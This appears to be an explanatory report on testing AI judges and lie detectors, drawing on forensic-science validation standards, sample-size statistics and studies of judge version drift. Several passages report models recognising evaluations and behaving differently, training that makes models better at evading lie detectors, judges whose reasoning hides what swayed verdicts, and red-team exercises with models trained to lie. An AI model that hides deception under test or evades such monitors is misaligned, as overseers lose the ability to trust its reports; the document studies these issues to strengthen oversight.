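An AI judge can give thousands of verdicts at little cost. The 169 examiners in the 2011 fingerprint study judged about 100 pairs each, whereas Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) collected 18,240 verdicts from three AI judges for *Context Over Content*. Large samples matter most when errors are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a false positive rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 honest statements with no false alarms, more than anyone could reasonably ask one examiner to judge. The tester must still establish the ground truth for each statement.

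It is also clearer which procedure an AI judge's error rate describes. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* points out that fingerprint examiners have no standardised method, so their measured error rates do not describe any particular procedure. The operator of an AI judge can record the model version, prompt, settings and threshold, and someone else can repeat the test. The repetition is exact only if the operator can switch off the randomness in the model's output. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had language models review papers submitted to a machine learning conference. When Guo reran four of the models, each switched between one and five of about two dozen papers from acceptance to rejection or the reverse.

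Researchers can also change one detail and rerun the same items on an AI judge, which will not remember the first attempt. To do something similar with fingerprint examiners, Dror's team used prints that the examiners had judged five years earlier. Gupta and colleagues had AI judges mark 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, then added a sentence about what would happen to the model that wrote them. The judges mostly became more lenient. The largest shift was in a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which went from flagging 33.1% of subtly harmful responses to flagging 23.3% when the prompt said that high scores would lead to the model's release. The judges usually flagged fewer harmless responses too, so the added sentence acted partly like a higher threshold for flagging. These were older models judging safety, so the same figures may not apply to judgments of truth.

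Blind testing should also be easier with AI judges. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) quotes the director of the Houston laboratory, who describes real evidence as "decayed, smelly, sticky, foul and unusual", which makes it hard to imitate. A text item for an AI judge is much easier to disguise. The result from Gupta and colleagues suggests that the test prompt also has to match the one in ordinary use. If only the ordinary prompt mentions consequences, the test may measure the judge at a different threshold.

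Researchers can record an AI judge's activations but cannot yet interpret them reliably, so being able to look inside the judge is a smaller advantage over human examiners than it seems. Albright and colleagues note that nobody can inspect how a fingerprint examiner measures similarity or how much similarity the examiner requires. They discuss a proposal that courts require AI systems to have workings people can follow, and observe that human examiners would largely fail the same test.

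A judge's written reasoning is easier to read, but it can leave out what changed the verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 pieces of reasoning for any acknowledgement of the added sentence and found none. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) varied irrelevant details, such as an author's age or gender, and found that the judges' reasoning rarely mentioned them, even when the verdicts changed sharply. In both studies, the researchers found the bias by comparing verdicts, which does not require access to the judge's reasoning.

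### What makes their errors worse

In the 2011 fingerprint study, no two examiners made the same false identification. Copies of an AI judge, however, have the same weaknesses. If one wrongly flags a nervous traveller at a border crossing, the traveller will probably fail at every other crossing that uses the same judge.

As with panels of graders, adding a different AI judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two decision models, a different type of product, and found that the two types made correlated errors. Human raters supplied the answer key, so some of the shared errors may only reflect conventions that nobody had told the judges about.

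Some evidence for shared errors is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters chose unrelated probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half of the events happened, their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.86.

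A single shared judge also has the advantage that one correction can fix every copy. An operator who has kept the inputs can then rerun all the old cases. By contrast, the FBI had still not announced the end of its hair review more than ten years after starting it.

But an AI judge may not stay the same for long. Guo notes that Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the last version's acceptance rate was 52 percentage points lower than the first's. On a smaller sample, the first version favoured acceptance in 82% of its reviews and the last in 12%, compared with 31% for human reviewers. The two versions still ranked papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on another sample, so a new acceptance threshold might correct much of the shift.

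Choosing a new threshold would not work for the upgrade from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026). The newer version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so no threshold could separate them. After the upgrade, 59% of the proposals originally rated in the top 30% dropped out of that group, compared with about 70% if the new group had been chosen at random.

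These studies concern the quality of papers and proposals, not truth, but they show that an error rate measured on one version may not apply to the next. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), all five version changes altered how severely a model marked essays, but not always in the same direction, so operators can't assume that a newer version is stricter. An upgrade may still be worthwhile. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that a very small model changed 32% of its verdicts when the order of two answers was reversed, compared with 12–15% for much stronger models.

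A language model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas a cartridge case has the same marks whether or not it is part of a study. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. Some of this may come from subject matter, because the test transcripts included more short questions and the real ones more coding. The models were also asked directly, so the results do not show how often they think about tests unprompted. But Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 shows significant awareness of being evaluated and does not always put it into words.

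A model's awareness that it is being tested can change its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert behaviour, and adding reasoning about being tested reduced it. If a model lies less when it recognises a test, a lie detector could look accurate in testing because the lies it would miss never occur there. Graders are less affected because the truth of a claim does not depend on why the model made it.

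Training a model against a lie detector can also change the behaviour the detector measures. Cundy and Gleave (2025) found in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that this training can make the model either more honest or better at evading detection.

### Are courtroom standards too strict for triage?

Someone who uses an AI judge only to decide what to look at first could object that courtroom standards are irrelevant, because a false match in court can send a person to prison, while a false alarm in an audit wastes a few minutes of reading. Some polygraph examiners take a similar view of the polygraph. One told Michigan Public (2025) that the test can help an investigation but should not be the "end-all".

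The objection is right that triage needs less accuracy. The weak detector in the earlier auditing example, which flagged 40% of lies and 10% of honest answers, roughly tripled the auditor's chance of finding a lie. But a detector that flagged 40% of both would be no better than choosing answers to read at random. The auditor could not tell the two detectors apart without measured error rates.

People also tend to treat screening results as verdicts. According to Stanciuc, the Pentagon's budget request for its AI polygraph includes "decision aids", which suggests that a person would still decide. The National Research Council likewise advised agencies not to act on a failed polygraph alone. Yet *Failed polygraph played role in the loss of Trump ally Kurt Olsen's security clearance* (Goudsward, Landay and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Justice Department ended the clearance of Olsen, one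 of its lawyers, after he failed a test. The două sources said that the result played a role, but it was unclear whether other factors did too. Olsen called any suggestion of a revoked clearance false. CBS News' *Pentagon disclosure about fired general's failed polygraph may have violated privacy laws* (2026) describes an official disclosing a general's failed tests after the general was dismissed. Even if the tests played no part in the dismissal, disclosing the results made them count against him publicly.

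Cases like these don't show how often screening results become verdicts, because a failed test that leads only to a few more questions doesn't make the news. Loconte's participants even discounted an AI system's confident accusations. But screening can do harm without a verdict. From 2007, the US Transportation Security Administration trained airport staff to pick out suspicious passengers using 94 criteria, including very brief facial expressions. The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* (2026) reports that the programme cost $900 million by 2013, lacked scientific validation and resulted in racial profiling.

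The triage objection is therefore strongest for auditors searching a language model's transcripts and weakest for agencies screening people. Graders fall in between because a developer may use one to find answers worth checking, but readers will treat its scores as results once they appear in a public ranking.

A tool is probably being used for triage if a flag has no further consequences when the follow-up finds nothing. An auditor who rereads a flagged answer and sees no problem can move on to the next one, but CIA officers with unresolved polygraph results were in effect suspended, some for years.

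## How to test an AI judge before relying on it

Most of what a good test needs has already been published, although much of it was aimed at human examiners. In 2023 Nicholas Scurich, David Faigman and Thomas Albright proposed four guidelines for deciding whether a forensic comparison method is valid. There should be a plausible reason for the method to work. Studies of it should be well designed and resemble real cases. Other researchers should be able to reproduce the results. Examiners should have a sound way to get from an error rate, which describes many cases, to a statement about the case in front of them. The guidelines are modelled on Austin Bradford Hill's list of considerations for deciding whether something such as smoking causes a disease, and like that list, they have no pass mark.

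OSAC, a network of committees that NIST set up to develop forensic standards, has published advice on using accuracy tests to find a method's "range of validity". For AI graders, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, by James Fiedler, includes a seven-point checklist for reports. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Chungpa Lee and colleagues, explains how to calculate confidence intervals. None of these covers every step, so the rest have to come from the forensic and AI cases.

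| Step | Published proposal | Inferred from the cases |
|---|---|---|
| State the exact claim and use | PCAST; Fiedler | Say whether the judge assesses honesty or accuracy |
| Show that the signal exists | Scurich and colleagues | Rule out things that merely accompany lying |
| Get ground truth independent of the judge | PCAST; Cooney and colleagues | Don't let the verdict decide which cases get an answer |
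| Sample items from the intended use | PCAST; Scurich and colleagues | Count templates and speakers as well as items |
| Fix the threshold and the treatment of abstentions in advance | PCAST, for the analysis as a whole | Say how "uncertain" will count |
| Have outsiders run the test blind | PCAST; Cooney and colleagues | Use the same prompt as in ordinary use |
| Report errors by subgroup, with confidence intervals | PCAST; Fiedler; Lee and colleagues | Publish the full table of verdicts |
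| Insert known items during use | PCAST, for forensic laboratories | Do the same with AI judges and their human reviewers |
| Retest after any change | Fiedler, for a change in the judged model | Retest after a change in the judge or its prompt too |

### The claim and the signal

The claim that an AI judge "detects deception" is too vague to test. PCAST's finding on software for DNA mixtures is a better model because it was limited to specific conditions. PCAST accepted that some programs worked on mixtures of three people if there was enough DNA and the smallest contributor had supplied at least 20% of it. It expected this range to grow as researchers published more evidence.

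An equally precise claim for an AI judge might concern one version of a model that answers customers' questions about refunds in English. The claim would be that the judge flags statements the model believes are false, wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of honest replies, and passes each flag to a person who can look up the customer's account. For a grader, Fiedler also wants the report to specify whether the goal is to estimate one model's accuracy or to compare two models, because comparisons are more fragile.

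Before running a large test, developers should check that the judge responds to what it supposedly detects. This check applies the plausibility guideline. For a probe, they could compare pairs of true and false answers given under the same instructions. The probes that reacted to disobedience instead of lying failed such a test so badly that a few pairs would have revealed the problem.

A large test can establish that an AI judge works even if nobody can explain why. But an explanation gives some reason to expect the same results in conditions the test didn't cover. Without one, claims about how well the judge works should be limited to conditions close to those tested.

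### Ground truth and test items

The people who determine the correct answers should not see the judge's verdicts. They should also try to establish the truth for every item in the sample, because investigating only the items the judge flagged will repeat the mistake of the polygraph studies that relied on confessions.

The hardest answers to get are about what a language model believes. Cooney and colleagues sort the evidence into three kinds. Behavioural evidence comes from what the model says or does elsewhere, such as acting on the belief in an unrelated task. Internal evidence comes from the model's activations. Instillation evidence comes from how the model acquired the belief, for example from a widely known fact in its training data. They don't consider any single approach sufficient, so testers should check whether several agree.

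They also warn against changing the belief while checking it. Testers sometimes write the first words of a model's reply and let the model continue. Starting the reply with "The answer is" is probably harmless, but starting it with part of the answer might create the belief they are looking for.

Honest items are easier to sample than lies because testers can draw them at random from ordinary use, which will include the fiction, role-play and awkward questions that cause false alarms. If lies are rare, a random sample will contain hardly any, so testers will have to collect or create them separately. They can still measure sensitivity and the false positive rate using separate sets of lies and honest items.

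### How many honest items

Suppose a judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest items. The chance that it flags none of $n$ independent honest items is $(1-f)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $f$ at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad f = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula for the upper limit on a side effect's rate when no patient in a medical trial suffers it. Applied to an AI judge, the formula gives the earlier figure of about 3,000 honest items for a limit of 0.1%. A judge with a higher rate would probably raise at least one false alarm on that many items. But a clean result doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%, because that chance also depends on what people knew about the judge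 beforehand.

Every false alarm increases the number of items needed.

| False alarms in the test | Honest items needed to show a rate below 0.1% (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |
| 12 | 19,450 |

Testers have to choose the number of items in advance. If they keep adding items until the confidence limit looks good enough, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

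The smallest test can also often fail a judge that meets the claim. A judge with a true rate of 0.05%, half of what the claim allows, would raise at least one false alarm in 3,000 items, and so fail, about 78% of the time. With 19,450 items and up to 12 false alarms allowed, it would pass about 82% of the time. A developer who expects a few errors should plan for a much larger test than the rule of three gives.

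### Items from a few templates

The calculation assumes that the items are independent. Suppose testers write 30 templates and fill each one with 100 different combinations of names and places, for a total of 3,000 items. The judge may flag nearly all 100 versions of a template if the wording triggers it, and none otherwise. The testers then learn little more than how the judge reacts to 30 wordings. In the extreme case, where the judge treats all versions of a template alike, a test with no errors gives an upper limit on the error rate of about 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

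Usually the names and places will matter a little too. If each template produces $k$ items, and the judge's errors on two items from the same template have a correlation of $\rho$, survey statisticians would estimate the equivalent number of independent items as

$$\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 items are worth about 275, and the upper limit is about 1.1%.

For example, the prompted test set that Cooney and colleagues built for lie detectors has about 5,000 items but only 64 prompts of each kind. About 2,500 of the items should be honest. If a detector raised no false alarms on them, the upper limit on its false alarm rate would be 0.12% if the items were independent, and 4.6% if the prompt alone determined the verdict. The trivia questions also varied, so the right figure would be between the two.

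A test in which the judge makes no errors can't show whether its errors are correlated within templates. Testers can check whether the judge's raw scores cluster by template or, more cautiously, count templates instead of items. If the judge makes some errors, testers can calculate the confidence interval by repeatedly resampling whole templates, which follows Fiedler's advice to resample at the level that matches the design. The same applies when many items come from the same speaker, as with iBorderCtrl's many video segments of a few people.

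Each subgroup needs enough test items of its own. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups such as age groups.

By the rule in that guide, 3,000 honest items spread evenly over ten languages would give a limit of about 1% for each language, compared with 0.1% for the whole set. Testers should choose the subgroups in advance and give little weight to a single odd result. Each 95% limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so it would not be surprising if one limit among 20 subgroups were too low.

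### Fixed rules and outside testers

Developers should choose the threshold on one set of items and measure the errors on another. Cooney and colleagues tuned their detectors' settings on 3,000 items that shared no prompts or questions with the test set.

The rules should also cover "uncertain" verdicts. One reasonable rule is to count "uncertain" as a failure to catch a lie or a failure to clear an honest speaker, and to report these failures separately from wrong verdicts.

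Drug trials offer a model for the outsiders' role. The company pays for the trial, but independent doctors run it, and US regulators expect the rules for analysing the results to be set beforehand. Similarly, outside testers of an AI judge could keep the answers to themselves, submit the items through the ordinary interface and publish the result whatever it is. PCAST quotes the president of the leading US company that sells proficiency tests to forensic laboratories as saying that "easy tests are favored by the community", so the testers should also choose the items without needing the developer's approval.

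A language model may try to evade a lie detector, and an ordinary sample of conversations won't represent such attempts. Cooney and colleagues therefore recommend exercises with two teams. A red team builds a set of conversations, some of which contain lies, and may train models specially for this. A blue team then tries to find the lies without raising too many false alarms. The rules should make the blue team's task at least as hard as in real use.

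That is difficult to arrange. The red team has to prove that its models are lying, which limits it to lies that somebody can detect. It also has far less computing power than the companies whose training might produce a real liar. And a model might recognise the exercise and lie clumsily, saving its subtler lies for later. Cooney and colleagues think this last problem may be easier to solve than it sounds, because the red team can measure whether a model evaded the detector and train it to evade. But that training could weaken the evidence about what the model believes. Their study did not include such an exercise, which they see as an important next step.

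### Screening a million replies a day

Suppose a company wants to screen a million of its model's replies a day, 100 of which are lies, and the judge catches 80 of the lies. The number of false alarms depends on how low a false positive rate the company can establish.

| Upper limit on the false positive rate | Honest items needed, with no false alarms | False alarms a day at the limit | Share of flags that are lies |
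|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 100 | 44% |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 10 | 89% |

If one person can review 100 flags a day, a judge at the 0.1% limit would require about 11 reviewers. To act on flags without review, a company would need a limit closer to the one in the bottom row, but few companies could label the 300,000 replies that row requires.

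The company can get much of this evidence without labels by running the judge on live replies for a day while nobody acts on the verdicts. If the judge flags 600 of the million replies, its false positive rate that day is at most about 0.06%, even if every flag is wrong, because nearly all the replies are honest. This doesn't work if lies are common, and the average could hide a much higher rate for one group of users.

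A trial run won't reveal how many lies the judge misses. If 20 missed lies are among more than 999,000 unflagged replies, someone who reads 3,000 of those replies at random will probably find none. The company should spend most of its labelling effort on lies, and insert known lies among the replies the judge checks once it is in use. The US Transportation Security Administration tests its baggage screeners in a similar way, by sending weapons and explosives through checkpoints inside luggage.

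If the company inserts 100 known lies a month and the judge catches 80, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 71% to 87%. That is precise enough to reveal a fall to 50%. The inserted lies also test the reviewers, who may have become so used to false alarms that they dismiss a real lie. The company has to keep a record of the inserted items so that it can remove them from its statistics and make sure nobody acts on them.

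### When to test again

If the company has kept its labelled items, it can check a new version of the judge by running it on them, without any new human work. A change in the judged model takes more work to check, because the new model will write different answers and people will have to label some of them to find out whether the judge's error rates still hold. For probes, a new model usually also means a new judge. Cooney and colleagues trained separate probes for every model, including each model organism.

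Small changes in wording can also affect the results. Cooney and colleagues tried three versions of the question that their probe relies on. Asking "did you lie" gave a median balanced accuracy of 0.82 across models, while asking whether the answer was honest, or whether it was truthful, gave 0.79. The difference was larger for some models, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the scores were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74.

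Companies that rent a judge from another developer may not notice when it changes. Running the same small set of items every day would reveal a sudden shift in its verdicts. The set should stay private while it is in use, since a later model could learn the answers from a published copy. PCAST wants proficiency tests published afterwards so that other scientists can assess them, and a company could likewise publish each set when it retires it.

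### Matching the evidence to the use

PCAST accepts a wider range of methods in investigations than in court testimony, and Cooney and colleagues set a higher standard for a detector used to support claims about a model's beliefs than for one that only helps with an audit. The table applies the same idea to five uses. Its levels and wording are inferred from the cases, and its figures are invented.

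| Use | Evidence needed | Wording it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Research signal | Results better than chance on labelled items | "In 80% of pairs, the prompted lie scored higher than the honest answer. Nobody has tested other kinds of lies." |
| Trigger for human review | Both error rates, measured on items from the intended use | "Flagged for review. About 1 in 14 flagged replies is a lie." |
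| Public score | Human labels for each model, confidence intervals and an outside check | "82% of this model's claims were true (95% interval 78–86%). Its lead over the next model is within the margin of error." |
| Sanction against a person | Blind tests by at least two outside groups, limits for relevant subgroups, and other evidence about the case | "Testers found no false alarms in 30,000 independent honest statements, so the rate could be as high as 1 in 10,000. The flag alone does not prove a lie." |
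| Safety claim about a model | Adversarial tests on many different models, with every assumption written down | "The detector caught the lie in all 60 test models. If this model is like them, the chance of a miss is below about 5%." |

The wording for sanctions has to address the last of the 2023 guidelines, which covers reasoning from many cases to one. An error rate is an average, and a particular statement may be much harder to judge than the average test item. Even if it isn't, the probability that the person lied depends on the other evidence. In the screening example, only 44% of the judge's flags would be correct at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

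Cooney and colleagues propose supporting safety claims with a written, structured argument. The argument links a claim about what the model believes to measurements, such as how often the detector misses lies, and to assumptions, such as that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Writing these down makes the weakest part of the argument easier to find.

The sample-size rule suggests one reason current evidence can't support a strong claim of this kind. For a claim about a new model, the number of models tested matters more than the number of lies. Even if a detector had caught the lies of all 13 model organisms that Cooney and colleagues trained, the upper limit on its miss rate for another model of the same sort would be about 21%. Counting the seven kinds of hidden behaviour instead of the 13 models raises the limit to about 35%. A model that developed a hidden goal on its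 own might not be of the same sort.

PCAST would bar experts from ever calling an error rate "zero", "negligible" or "vanishingly small", or claiming "100 percent certainty". It also rejects the argument that a test worked this time even though it seldom does. An AI judge that rarely catches lies may raise more false alarms than correct flags. When the results are poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the statistical method that gives the most favourable answer.

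### What testing costs

Testing a judge mainly takes people's time. If it takes five minutes to establish whether a reply is true, 3,000 replies take 250 hours, or about six weeks of one person's work. A company that screens a million replies a day can easily spare that time, but a research group may not be able to. A group that wants only a research signal can test the judge on a few hundred replies, as long as it doesn't claim a low false positive rate.

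Estimating a single public score may take fewer human labels without a grader. Take the earlier example of a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and a model that is right 90% of the time. By the formula that Lee and colleagues use, estimating the model's accuracy to within five percentage points would take about 640 human labels if half of them were for wrong answers. Their method of dividing the labels according to where the grader's errors matter most would reduce this to about 425. Without the grader, people could get the same precision by marking about 140 randomly chosen answers. A grader could save labels if it were more accurate, or if its error rates had proved stable across several models.

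Several developers could also share the cost of having one outside laboratory build and label a set of test items, provided that the items resemble those each developer's judge will evaluate.

### When there is no independent ground truth

Sometimes nobody can establish the right answers needed to test a judge. PCAST advised federal prosecutors not to offer testimony based on a forensic method without adequate studies and, if they had to offer it, to tell the court plainly that evidence for the method was missing. A company could similarly withhold an untested judge's verdicts from anyone who might act on them.

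It may be possible to replace the claim with one that people can check. For example, a judge of an AI agent could look for reports that contradict the record of the agent's actions. The judge would then detect false reports instead of lies, which may be all the user needs.

In other cases the answer becomes known later. A company can store the judge's verdicts on forecasts or unfinished investigations and check them on a set date. It should follow up cases the judge cleared as carefully as cases the judge flagged.

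Agreement between AI judges, or between a judge and people, is a poor substitute for measuring how often the judge is right, as it was in bite-mark analysis. A developer who has measured only agreement should display the score with the notice "Nobody has measured how often this score is right."
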